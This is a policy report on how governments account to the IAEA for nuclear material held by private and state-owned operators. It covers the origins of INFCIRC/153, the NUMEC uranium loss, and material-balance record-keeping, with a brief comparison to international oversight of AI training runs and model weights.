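# State accounting for nuclear material at private plants under IAEA safeguards, and its use as a model for AI companies

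## Nuclear safeguards and the companies that run nuclear plants

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system, uses to verify that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. *Treaty Verification* (2025), a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes concluding and carrying out safeguards agreements as the IAEA's main job in non-proliferation. Almost all of these agreements are with governments, but much of the material belongs to companies or sits in plants that companies run. A government therefore answers to the IAEA for uranium and plutonium that it may never have handled. It does this through a state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC), which consists of the laws, authority, records and reports it uses to track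 the material under its jurisdiction.

### Why civil plants hold material usable in bombs

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, which enrichment plants produce, usually by spinning uranium gas through a long series of centrifuges. Uranium is classed as low-enriched below 20 per cent and highly enriched from 20 per cent up. Weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent. The same machines can produce all of these. Enriching uranium to 4.5 per cent takes roughly two thirds of the separation work needed to reach 90 per cent, because most of the work is removing uranium-238 at the start.

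Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, so every utility that burns ordinary fuel also makes plutonium. A large light-water reactor, the common type, discharges some 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1 per cent of which is plutonium. While the plutonium stays in the spent fuel, intense radiation makes it very hard to steal or use. Reprocessing plants remove this protection by dissolving the fuel and chemically separating the plutonium, normally so that utilities can reuse it in fresh fuel.

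### The treaty bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, it keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy and to trade in the equipment and material for it, and the five promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Many of the other members think the five have neglected that promise.

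Article III provides a check on this exchange. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. All members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, must also refuse to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. This export rule can matter as much to a company as the inspections, because a utility in a country without safeguards would struggle to buy a foreign reactor or its fuel.

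During the negotiations in the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and other industrial states without nuclear weapons complained that inspectors would burden their firms and perhaps learn their secrets, while American and Soviet competitors would not be inspected. The United States offered to open its own civil plants to the IAEA partly to address that complaint.

### The kinds of agreement

Article III requires comprehensive safeguards agreements, which are modelled on INFCIRC/153, an IAEA document from the early 1970s. Under these agreements, the state accepts safeguards on all source and special fissionable material in its peaceful activities, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). Source material is natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium; special fissionable material is plutonium, enriched uranium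 and uranium-233. The safeguards apply regardless of who owns the material.

States with little or no nuclear material may add a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures, but they must still run an SSAC. Many states also have an Additional Protocol, based on INFCIRC/540, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more places than the comprehensive agreement does.

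Article III of the NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards at home. Each has a voluntary offer agreement, under which the state lists civil facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to safeguard. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. Their item-specific agreements cover only particular facilities, material or equipment, often because a foreign supplier made safeguards a condition of the sale. A private fuel plant in Japan and one in the United States may therefore do the same work under quite different international obligations.

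### The IAEA, the state authority and the operator

Day to day, safeguards involve the IAEA, a state authority and an operator. The operator is the company or body that runs a facility and holds the material. It measures and records what comes in, what goes out and what remains. The state authority is the government body that runs the SSAC. It collects and checks the operators' figures and sends reports to the IAEA, which compares them with the plant's records and with its own measurements. In the United Arab Emirates, for instance, the authority is the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, and the operator at the Barakah power station is a subsidiary of a state-owned energy company. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reported that the country had received the IAEA's highest assurance for a fourth year. The IAEA bases that judgement on both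 the state's information and its own checks.

The operator is not a party to the safeguards agreement. Its duties come from national law or its licence, and if it keeps poor records, the IAEA raises the matter with the government. Companies still affect how well the system works, most of all when they design plants. In *Viewpoint*, written for the nuclear industry's news service, IAEA safeguards evaluator Madden (2026) urges designers to plan for inspection from the start, because modifying a finished plant to allow for it is expensive.

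### How much material, and how soon

The objective of safeguards under INFCIRC/153 is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. The document doesn't define "timely" or "significant" numerically, so the IAEA worked out both in practice.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be excluded. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium it is 75 kg of contained uranium-235, because the material would need further enrichment to be used in a bomb. These amounts allow for manufacturing losses and are more conventions than physical limits. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled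 designer could make a bomb with much less than 8 kg. The IAEA does not distinguish civil from military plutonium. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can have plutonium exempted for its isotopic composition only if more than 80 per cent of it is plutonium-238, a far higher share than in plutonium from ordinary power reactors.

Industrial plants handle large amounts of nuclear material compared with these thresholds. The light-water reactor described above makes about 200 kg of plutonium a year, or 25 significant quantities, contained in its spent fuel. The privately owned reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium, or a thousand significant quantities.

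How quickly the IAEA needs to detect a diversion depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already separated might take days or weeks, plutonium in spent fuel a few months, and low-enriched uranium up to a year. The IAEA's traditional goals are to detect diversion of these materials within one month, three months and one year, respectively. Inspectors therefore visit a store of separated plutonium far more often than a warehouse of fresh reactor fuel.

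More recently the IAEA has begun to plan around whole states as well as individual stores of material. Its analysts work out the routes by which a state could obtain weapon-usable material and estimate how long each would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) classifies a route of two years or less as near term, one of two to five years as medium term and anything longer as long term. The IAEA gives the most attention to short routes and to those involving enrichment, reprocessing or separated material. By mid-2025 it had applied the revised method to 45 states, and the expected number of visits stayed level or fell in almost all of them.

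### Who owns the plants

Ownership of nuclear plant operators varies widely, even within one country. In the United States, Constellation Energy, a listed company, runs the largest fleet of reactors, but the federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs seven. In Japan, Kansai Electric Power is an ordinary listed utility. Tokyo Electric Power is also listed, but a state-backed fund took a majority of its votes in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. In Canada, Bruce Power, a private partnership, leases its reactors from a company owned by the province of Ontario. South Korea's reactor operator is a subsidiary of a listed utility that is majority-owned by the state.

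State ownership is more extensive in France, Russia and China. The French state bought out the last private shareholders of the utility EDF in 2023. Russia's Rosatom, a state corporation, handles nearly every stage from uranium to power stations, and state-owned groups dominate the industry in China.

Companies that make reactor fuel or enrich uranium often have owners and plants in several countries. Westinghouse, which belongs to the Canadian firms Brookfield and Cameco, makes fuel in the United States, Sweden and Britain. Urenco enriches uranium in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE share the rest. The state where a plant stands is responsible for it, so nobody has to divide responsibility among the owners. The United States is responsible for Urenco's plant in New Mexico,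 and Germany for the one at Gronau. Japan is responsible for Japan Nuclear Fuel, a company at Rokkasho set up by the country's power utilities.

### The scale of the system

The IAEA publishes its findings each year in a Safeguards Statement. It reported that in 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, which include more than routine inspections. These activities took place at over 1,300 facilities and "locations outside facilities", such as universities that hold small amounts of nuclear material. The statement for 2025 was out by July 2026, and the Egyptian news site El Balad reported its main figures in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

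| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States for which the IAEA applied safeguards | 190 | 190 |
| Facilities and other locations | over 1,300 | over 1,400 |
| Verification activities in the field | over 3,000 | nearly 3,000 |
| States with a comprehensive agreement | 182 | 182 |
| Of these, states that also have an Additional Protocol | 137 | 138 |
| States where all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use | 75 | 75 |
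| States with a protocol where the IAEA could vouch only for declared material | 61 | 63 |
| States without a protocol where the IAEA could vouch only for declared material | 31 | 32 |
| States with an outdated small quantities protocol and no conclusion | 15 | 11 |

*Figures for 2024 from the IAEA; for 2025 from El Balad, reporting the IAEA's statement.*

The 2025 numbers are second-hand, but other accounts match them. In a June statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the EU (2026) also reported that 75 states had the full conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) likewise reports nearly 3,000 verifications, and adds nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals that inspectors verified. The number of states varies between sources. Xinhua gives 191 for 2025,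 which matches the number with agreements in force and probably includes North Korea, where the IAEA applies no safeguards. Madden gives 192 for July 2026, most likely because Guinea and Somalia brought agreements into force that year.

For most states, the IAEA vouches only for the material that the government has declared. It also concludes that nothing undeclared exists in 75 states, fewer than half of those with comprehensive agreements. The totals also don't show where verification has broken down. The EU noted that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities, and the IAEA (2026) told its Board in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February.

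### Compute, training runs and model weights

Private companies also own many of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2023 executives and researchers have proposed an "IAEA for AI". A training run is a long computation, often on many thousands of chips at once, in which a developer adjusts the numbers inside a model until it does its tasks well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model on other suitable chips. If governments agreed to limit training runs or to keep certain weights secure, each would have to answer to the others for companies' data centres and files, much as Japan answers for the plutonium at Rokkasho. However, a theft of plutonium reduces the amount that a plant operator can weigh, whereas someone can steal model weights by copying the file and leaving the original in place.

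## How a state answers for nuclear material held by private firms

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement has only two parties, the Agency and a state. The Japanese government must therefore account to the Agency for the plutonium that a company's employees handle every day at Rokkasho, and it has to use Japanese law to get the information from the company.

### What the state promises

Agreements based on INFCIRC/153 follow its wording closely. For example, Article 31 of East Germany's agreement, published in the country's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt (1972), repeats paragraph 31 of the model with "the G.D.R." in place of "the State".

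The state's undertaking in paragraph 1, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), covers peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". Because of the words "under its control anywhere", a government that ran a laboratory abroad would have to accept safeguards there too.

This responsibility does not cover mining or ore processing. The full procedures begin when uranium or thorium that is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment leaves the plant that produced it. They end when the IAEA determines that the material no longer exists, or that nobody could practicably recover it or put it to a relevant nuclear use. Sales between companies within one country do not change which government is responsible. If a company exports material, its government stays responsible until the importing state takes over, which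 happens at the latest when the shipment arrives. Countries that the shipment only passes through take on no responsibility for it.

Paragraph 7 requires the state to set up and maintain an SSAC for all this material. The IAEA must be able to verify the system's findings, and its verification must include independent measurements and observations. Under paragraph 31, the IAEA must make full use of the state's system and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily.

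Paragraph 32 sets out what the state's system should contain. The system is built on material balance areas, within which the operator can measure every transfer in or out and the stock inside. For each area, the system needs a way to measure what arrives, what the plant produces, ships or loses, and what is left, and to estimate the possible error in those measurements. A shipper and a receiver often record different weights for the same batch, so the system needs a procedure for reviewing the differences. It also needs procedures for taking a physical inventory and for evaluating unmeasured stock and losses, along with records, reports to the IAEA and some check that people follow the rules. A state that has only reactors and storage sites can use a simpler system. *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* written shortly before 1975,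 explains that inspectors usually verify reactor fuel by counting identifiable items, which makes reports on measurement error unnecessary.

None of these paragraphs specifies who does the measuring. Under paragraph 51, the state "shall arrange that records are kept", and it can choose how. INFCIRC/153 does mention operators, but mostly to limit how much inspectors inconvenience them, and these provisions impose no obligations on the company. Inspectors may not run a plant or give orders to its staff, so they have to ask the operator when they want something done. The IAEA must try to minimise practical difficulties for operators when it inspects without notice. If it asks for something that causes a company extraordinary expense, it reimburses the company, provided that it agreed to do so beforehand.

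The state's responsibility doesn't depend on fault, either. Under paragraph 19, the IAEA's Board of Governors may act when it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It does not have to show that the government or anyone else took material. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board and take account of how much assurance the safeguards have already provided. Still, if a private company's books are too disordered for anyone to tell whether material is missing, the company's government has to answer to the Board.

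### From the agreement to the company's licence

A safeguards agreement is addressed to "the State", so it doesn't set out the duties of a company that makes fuel. In some countries a ratified treaty automatically becomes part of national law, but the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) advises even those countries to write specific regulations. The guide, which isn't binding, draws on the practice of many national authorities and describes how duties pass from the agreement down to individual employees.

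Parliament usually begins by passing a nuclear law that designates the state authority, prohibits activities that conflict with the country's non-proliferation commitments, and gives officials power to license, inspect and enforce. Regulations set out the details because governments can change them more easily than statutes. They typically require companies to take physical inventories, keep specified records, submit reports, give notice of imports and exports, and report promptly if material may be missing or someone has broken an IAEA seal.

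Unlike regulations, which apply to everybody, a licence applies to one holder, and its conditions can be very specific. They may fix the format and timing of the company's reports to the state authority, or require the company to admit IAEA inspectors and let samples leave the country. They may even cover the power supply and lighting for IAEA cameras. If the country has an Additional Protocol, the government must also report on some companies that need no licence, such as a manufacturer of centrifuge parts that never handles uranium. It can impose a duty to report on these companies only through general regulations. The guide mentions one authority that wrote to universities, hospitals and industrial radiography firms to inform them of their new obligations.

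Named people first take on the duty when a firm applies for a licence. The applicant may have to identify the manager responsible for safeguards and the plant's safeguards officers, and describe what those officers do. The application also explains how the plant will measure its material and control access to it. If the application is incomplete, the state authority sends it back. In one country, each facility operator must write a nuclear material accounting manual that covers all its procedures, and officials who audit the plant check whether staff follow it.

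Penalties are the last step in enforcement. According to the IAEA's *Bulletin* article, national rules may specify when the authorities can modify, suspend or revoke a company's permission to operate. The usual response to a bookkeeping failure is milder. The IAEA guide describes an authority whose inspectors kept finding the same accounting problem at nuclear power plants, so it worked with the operators to rewrite its guidance. The guide recommends reviewing the regulations after repeated breaches, which can be a sign that a rule is badly drafted.

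Canada and Japan organise this chain differently. Under Canada's Nuclear Safety and Control Act, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission may issue a licence only if the applicant will make adequate provision for measures that implement Canada's international obligations. A regulation under the Act requires every licensee to take all necessary measures to facilitate Canada's compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Commission writes the detailed accounting requirements, which are mostly the same for all companies, and it can fine a licensee or withdraw the licence. In Japan, each company that uses nuclear material drafts its own accounting rules and must have the Nuclear Regulation Authority approve them before it starts. Officials can then hold the company to those rules.

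Differences in scale matter at least as much. The IAEA guide includes a survey of five unnamed states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 4 | 8 | 2 | none | 2 |
| Lines of stock changes that facilities report in a year | 740 | 7,000 | 8 | none | 10 |
| National inspections of facilities in a year | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Operational staff on safeguards tasks | 2.5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
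| Staff authorised to carry out national inspections | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Share of staff time spent on safeguards | about 50% | about 60% | about 60% | about 25% | about 20% |

*Approximate figures from the IAEA guide. Material balance areas count as facilities here.*

State 2 covers eight facilities with the equivalent of about three full-time staff. State 5 has two facilities and less than half a full-time post, and nobody there has the authority to carry out a national inspection. When State 5 reports to the IAEA, it in effect passes on the operators' figures. That may be adequate for a couple of small sites with ten stock changes a year. Five states are too few to show what is typical, and it isn't clear from the guide whether any of them had accounting failures.

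Some of the authorities in the survey also oversee material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards. The IAEA grants these exemptions at a state's request and for limited amounts, including up to ten tonnes of natural uranium. State 1 had about 50 licensees that held only exempted material, and State 4 had 24. The guide recommends that national rules keep applying to such material, so a company's duties under those rules can be wider than its government's duties to the IAEA.

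### Delegating the work and keeping the responsibility

Governments need not do the accounting themselves. According to the IAEA's *Bulletin* article, only the state may engage in nuclear activities in some countries, while in many others private companies do so as well. Where private companies are involved, the government can delegate accounting and control measures to them or set up an independent organisation between itself and them. Japan has such an organisation, a non-profit foundation that processes the companies' reports for the government. According to the article, however, the body that makes sure everyone complies has to be governmental.

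A government remains responsible to the IAEA however it divides the work. The IAEA alone is responsible for detecting diversion in time, and it cannot delegate that task. It may adjust how much it inspects according to how well the state's system works, and some national authorities take their own measurements, which reduces the IAEA's workload.

The article also reports that experts met in Tokyo in November 1973 to work out what an SSAC should contain. They concluded that the purpose of such a system is to stop plant operators, individuals and groups under the state's jurisdiction from diverting material to "unauthorized uses". The national system is therefore meant to detect diversion by companies, employees or armed groups, while the IAEA checks whether the state itself has diverted material. If an employee steals plutonium, the national police are responsible for catching the thief, and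 the IAEA sees missing material that the government can't explain.

### What the industrial states wanted in 1970

This division of work came from a committee that the IAEA's Board set up in April 1970 to advise on the agreements the NPT required. Nearly 50 states took part. The IAEA's *Ready for negotiation* (1971) reports that the committee met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971 and reached consensus on every difficult point without a vote.

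The IAEA already had a safeguards system, but it covered only particular plants and consignments. The *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegatioin to IAEA Safeguards Committee*, an Australian government paper from June 1970, described that system as following even quite small quantities of material "for all time". The paper predicted that extending this approach to the world's growing nuclear industry could make costs extremely high within twenty years, and that efficiency would probably be low.

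Countries with large industries had strong bargaining power because several of them had signed the NPT but would ratify it only if they were satisfied with the safeguards agreement (Ungerer, 1971). Ungerer, West Germany's representative to the international organisations in Vienna, wrote in *Safeguards*, a set of short articles by committee members, that the committee's text had largely dispelled the industrial states' fears of unequal treatment. He was pleased that inspectors would normally see only agreed points in a plant, that the amount of inspection would be capped, and that the IAEA would collect as little information as possible and keep commercial secrets confidential. The national accounting system mattered to him because it would link the IAEA and plant operators. He expected the IAEA to "merely" verify the state's findings, which would cost less.

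Japan also worried about equal treatment. West Germany belonged to Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, which already had its own safeguards inspectors, and Japan did not want European companies to face lighter safeguards than Japanese ones. The *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegatioin to IAEA Safeguards Committee* records the Japanese position that every state or group of states should sign basically the same agreement, and that inspections should verify the state's or group's own system. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, who wrote alongside Ungerer and tried to reflect the feelings of colleagues in industry and government, wanted safeguards to rely largely on national findings. He did not want inspectors to be "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder". He pictured the fuel cycle as a series of blocks, where inspectors would follow what passed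 between the blocks and leave normal work and proprietary information inside them undisturbed.

American officials came to support the same arrangement for a different reason. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) argued in the same series that the IAEA could not practicably run the basic accounts itself, because it lacked the resources and the work would have intruded too far into the plants. But he insisted that a judgement of non-diversion must rest on objective evidence, not on information from the inspected party. Under paragraph 7, the IAEA starts from national accounts, as the industrial states wanted, and makes independent measurements, as the Americans wanted.

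These accounts come from people who had just finished a negotiation and were writing in the IAEA's own magazine, so one would expect them to sound pleased. Imai, the least satisfied, complained that delegates had sometimes agreed on wording without agreeing on what it meant, partly because they ran out of time, and that much would depend on the detailed arrangements each state still had to negotiate.

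### Why the state and not the company

Kratzer's point explains why the IAEA doesn't keep the books, but doesn't quite explain why it has no agreements with the companies themselves. It has none because a government can do four things that the IAEA can't.

A government can find out who holds nuclear material by making unlicensed possession illegal. The IAEA guide suggests permits even for hospitals and universities with small quantities. However, a register of licences leaves out anyone who holds material without having applied for one.

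A state can also compel companies to keep records and hand them over. As the IAEA pointed out in 1971, plant operators must track their material anyway for economic and safety reasons, which reduces the added burden. Ensuring that the records are accurate is harder. When uranium passes through a series of chemical processes, some always seems to disappear or appear between stages. The difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory is called material unaccounted for (MUF), and even an honest operator will have some.

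IAEA inspectors have no right of their own to enter a private building. A government can give them that right, usually by making access a condition of the firm's licence, and it can issue their visas and grant them legal immunity. Paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153 obliges the government to take whatever steps inspectors need to do their work.

Finally, a government can punish a company by withdrawing its licence, which would put it out of business. This is a far more immediate threat to a company than anything the IAEA's Board can do, since the Board deals only with states. The threat probably weakens as companies grow, because withdrawing the licence of a utility that supplies a large share of a country's electricity would hurt the government nearly as much as the utility.

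If a government has all four powers, one agreement per country is enough, because the IAEA can question the government and the government has authority over the firms. But a government may choose not to use its powers, so the IAEA still needs its own measurements even where the national authority is competent.

### The uranium missing from Apollo, Pennsylvania

The United States had these powers over the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) and still could not establish where its uranium had gone. NUMEC, a private company, made reactor fuel from enriched uranium and recovered uranium from scrap at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The plant was not under IAEA safeguards, so the case tests what a government can find out about a company but does not show how well INFCIRC/153 works.

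*Inquiry into Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (McTiernan, Nelson and colleagues, 1978), an internal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report, quotes the findings of a 1967 investigation by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO). NUMEC had taken periodic physical inventories, and the AEC, which then regulated private plants, had carried out several surveys. Yet in spring 1965 a significant quantity of enriched uranium could not be accounted for. The company's records were too poor to show when or how the losses occurred, but the AEC's reviews and other data suggested that they had built up over several years.

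The missing amount was about 200 pounds, or just over 90 kg. At a congressional hearing in 1977, Representative Paul Tsongas asked the NRC's senior staff official, Lee Gossick, whether 94 kg was significant. Gossick agreed that it was, but insisted there was no evidence that anyone had stolen that much. Tsongas asked whether he had any evidence that nobody had. Gossick replied that regulators relied on physical security as well as accounting. The uranium was weapons-grade, so the missing amount is more than three significant quantities by the IAEA's present measure.

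The GAO investigated again in 1978. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010), the auditors "cannot say whether or not there was a diversion". They found no evidence that anyone had located the 200 pounds. FBI agents told them there was circumstantial information pointing to a diversion but no substantive proof. The Energy Department and the NRC cooperated fully, but the CIA and the FBI repeatedly refused to hand over documents, so the auditors could not check everything they had heard.

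Some people have long suspected that the uranium went to Israel's weapons programme. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner who studied the case with his former colleague Roger Mattson, told the Federation of American Scientists that the circumstantial evidence supports this. He added that NUMEC's unexplained losses in the few years after 1965 were even larger. *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017), a local newspaper report, raises the possibility that the uranium is instead buried in the plant's old waste dump. Gilinsky and Mattson had much more information than the GAO did in 1978, but their conclusion is still inferred from circumstantial evidence, and the declassified reports don't settle the matter.

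The NUMEC case shows where the government's powers ran out. The AEC knew that NUMEC had the uranium, could demand its records and could send inspectors. But nobody could reconstruct the losses from those records, so regulators had no date to focus on and could not tell whether the uranium had been stolen or lost as waste. It is difficult to punish a company for diverting material when nobody can show that it did, so the AEC's power to punish NUMEC depended on how well the company had kept its books years earlier.

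The case also casts doubt on treating a government as a single well-informed party. McTiernan and colleagues summarise letters in which members of Congress and an NRC commissioner accused Gossick of misstating what the NRC believed. Intelligence officials had briefed the commissioners about Apollo without Gossick present. An NRC task force had also concluded that the agency lacked access to intelligence that mattered for its safeguards work. A state authority cannot report information to the IAEA if other parts of its government withhold it.

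If the plant had been in a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the government would have had to send the IAEA a special report without delay once it believed that more than an agreed amount of material might have been lost. The company's poor records would not have excused the government. If the IAEA could not verify that no material had been diverted, the question would have gone to its Board as a problem with that state. Even then, the loss might have gone unexplained, since the IAEA would have been working from the same bad records. In 1977, NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie concluded that, for regulatory purposes, the NRC had to assume that a diversion could have happened and write its requirements accordingly.

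### When the state owns the operator

NUMEC was at least a separate organisation from the officials who inspected it, but in many countries the state owns the company that runs the reactors, as with EDF in France and Rosatom in Russia. Paragraph 81(b) of INFCIRC/153 concerns how far operators are "functionally independent" of the state's accounting system, but the document has no rule about ownership.

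The IAEA decides how often and how intensively to carry out routine inspections partly by whether plant operators are independent of the state's accounting system. It also considers how promptly the state reports, whether the state's figures match the IAEA's own measurements, and how much material is unaccounted for. A state whose reactor operator also runs the national accounts is not in breach of its agreement, but it can expect more inspection, up to the ceilings in the agreement, because the IAEA gives less weight to the state's own checks.

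INFCIRC/153 does not define functional independence, but the IAEA guide indicates what it involves. The state authority should not be the reactor operator. Its independence also depends on who appoints and dismisses its head, on whether it has a reliable budget and enough technical staff, and on how it resolves disputes over its decisions. One country moved its authority from the ministry of trade and energy to the ministry of environment because the former was too close to the nuclear industry. The 1970s article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* similarly recommends that states running their own plants clearly separate responsibility for operating the plant from responsibility for the accounts.

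State ownership makes it easier for a government to get information and carry out inspections, but harder to punish violations. Ministers don't need a licence condition to find out what their own company holds, and no private owner can go to court to keep inspectors out. But a fine only moves money from one public account to another, and the energy minister may oppose a regulator who wants to shut down a state reactor. The government can still dismiss the managers, but it would have to admit that something had gone wrong at a company it is responsible for.

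A clear boundary helps most against the people the Tokyo experts had in mind, such as a plant manager who hides losses or an employee who steals. It protects much less if the government itself decides to divert material. Independent officials and the managers of a private company might object or leak the plan, which is an argument for having both. But a government that can license a company can also threaten it or take it over, and it can order its own regulator to keep quiet. The IAEA's own measurements, the part of paragraph 7 that Kratzer insisted on, are the safeguard against that.

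## Records, reports and material balances

When IAEA inspectors measure plutonium at a plant, they compare the result with a declared figure that originated in the operator's ledger. The IAEA must conclude by stating, for each accounting area, how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that amount is.

### Areas, measurement points and batches

Each set of accounts covers one material balance area, within which the operator can measure all transfers and stock. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Provision of Information to the IAEA* (2016) says that most facilities have a single area, but plants that make or reprocess fuel often have several. Companies don't report movements inside an area, so the IAEA sees more of the internal movements at a plant with more areas. The facility attachment, the document that sets out how safeguards apply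 at one facility, specifies the areas.

A key measurement point is a place within an area where the material is in a form that can be measured. The operator measures flows in or out at some of these points and stock at others. A batch is a portion of material that the operator treats as one unit at such a point, with a single set of measurements or specifications for its composition and quantity. It can be one fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) or several items with the same specifications.

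The IAEA's guide includes a sample entry for batch 045C8, a single item of spent fuel that one facility received from another in the same country on 15 December 2014. The batch contained 1,498 g of plutonium and about 163 kg of uranium, so it was probably one assembly from a power reactor.

### What the operator writes down

INFCIRC/153, as reproduced by FAS, requires two kinds of records for each area. The accounting records contain every change in the inventory, every measurement the operator uses to work out the stock, and every later adjustment or correction. For 045C8, they would show the date, the batch's name and origin, and separate weights for uranium and plutonium.

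The operating records contain the evidence for those figures. They cover the calibration of tanks and instruments, sampling and analysis, and estimates of error. They also describe how staff prepared and carried out a stocktaking, and what they did to find the cause and size of any accidental loss. An inspector who doubts that 045C8 contained 1,498 g of plutonium would use these records to check how staff arrived at the figure. NUMEC's records in the 1960s were too poor for such a check.

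The state must make sure that both kinds of records are kept for at least five years. That is long enough for an ordinary query, but some discrepancies build up over a longer period, including one at Tokai that grew over 25 years.

The rules also distinguish adjustments from corrections. An adjustment records a difference the operator has found, such as a shortfall at stocktaking. A correction fixes a mistake or updates an earlier measurement with a better one, and it must identify the entry it changes, which keeps the original figure traceable.

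### What the state reports, and when

The state authority turns the operator's entries into inventory change reports. It must send each one to the IAEA within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened or the operator established it. For a batch that arrived on 15 December 2014, the deadline was 30 January 2015, and the sample report is dated 24 January.

Many of these reports still use a layout that IAEA staff designed in the early 1970s for punched cards with 80 columns. Batch names in this layout can have only eight characters. A newer format allows sixteen, and the data is written as one long string of labelled values. Mistakes are still possible. In the guide's sample, the uranium in 045C8 weighs 163,257 g in the list of data but 163,275 g in the string beneath it.

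The report of an inventory change on the first day of a month may not reach the IAEA for about 60 days. This delay is within the three-month detection goal for spent fuel but exceeds the one-month goal for separated plutonium, so inspectors have to check the plant's own records on site.

About once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, identifying and measuring all the nuclear material in the area. The IAEA normally allows no more than 14 months between the inventories it verifies. Within 30 days of the inventory, the state must send the IAEA a material balance report, which compares the result with the books. The state attaches a physical inventory listing, which lists every batch separately, including any so small that its weight rounds to zero. Twice a year, the IAEA sends the state its own running total for each area, so either side can notice a mismatch.

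A special report on a possible loss has no fixed schedule. NUMEC's shortfall would have required one under a comprehensive agreement. An unusual incident can trigger a special report, as can an unexpected change in the containment, such as a wall or a sealed vessel, that would have let someone remove material. A significant delay in an international shipment can also trigger one. However, the duty to report depends on what the government believes, and a shortfall that grows by a few hundred grams a year may never produce the unusual incident that would require a report.

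### The balance itself

The book inventory is the result of the last physical inventory plus everything that has since come in, minus everything that has gone out. The physical inventory is what the operator actually finds. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between them:

MUF = beginning inventory + increases − decreases − ending inventory

Suppose that a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 395 kg. At the end of the year its staff find 53.8 kg. The material balance report would then contain these lines:

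| Line in the report | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 50.0 |
| Increases | 400.0 |
| Decreases | 395.0 |
| Ending book inventory | 55.0 |
| Shipper/receiver difference | 0.0 |
| Adjusted ending book inventory | 55.0 |
| Ending physical inventory | 53.8 |
| Material unaccounted for | 1.2 |

*A worked example. A positive MUF means that the plant holds less than its books show, and a negative one means that it holds more.*

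The shipper/receiver difference is zero here for simplicity. A plant that receives a batch must first enter the shipper's figure. If the plant receiving 045C8 later measured 1,470 g of plutonium instead of 1,498 g, it would record the 28 g difference and subtract it from its book inventory. MUF is calculated from the adjusted book figure, so it would not include those 28 g. A plant can therefore have a small MUF even if large amounts go missing between the shipper's estimate and its own first measurement.

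### Why MUF is rarely zero

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares nuclear material accounting to financial accounting but warns that the two differ vastly. A bank can count its notes exactly, but to work out how much plutonium is in a tank of solution, a technician has to measure the volume, take a representative sample and analyse its concentration. Each step adds some error.

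Part of the error is random. A reading comes out slightly high one day and slightly low the next, so over many batches these errors largely cancel. If each of 100 equal batches has an independent random error of 1 per cent, the error in the total is only 0.1 per cent. A systematic error doesn't shrink this way. If the calibration of a tank is 1 per cent off, the year's total is also 1 per cent off, however many batches pass through the tank.

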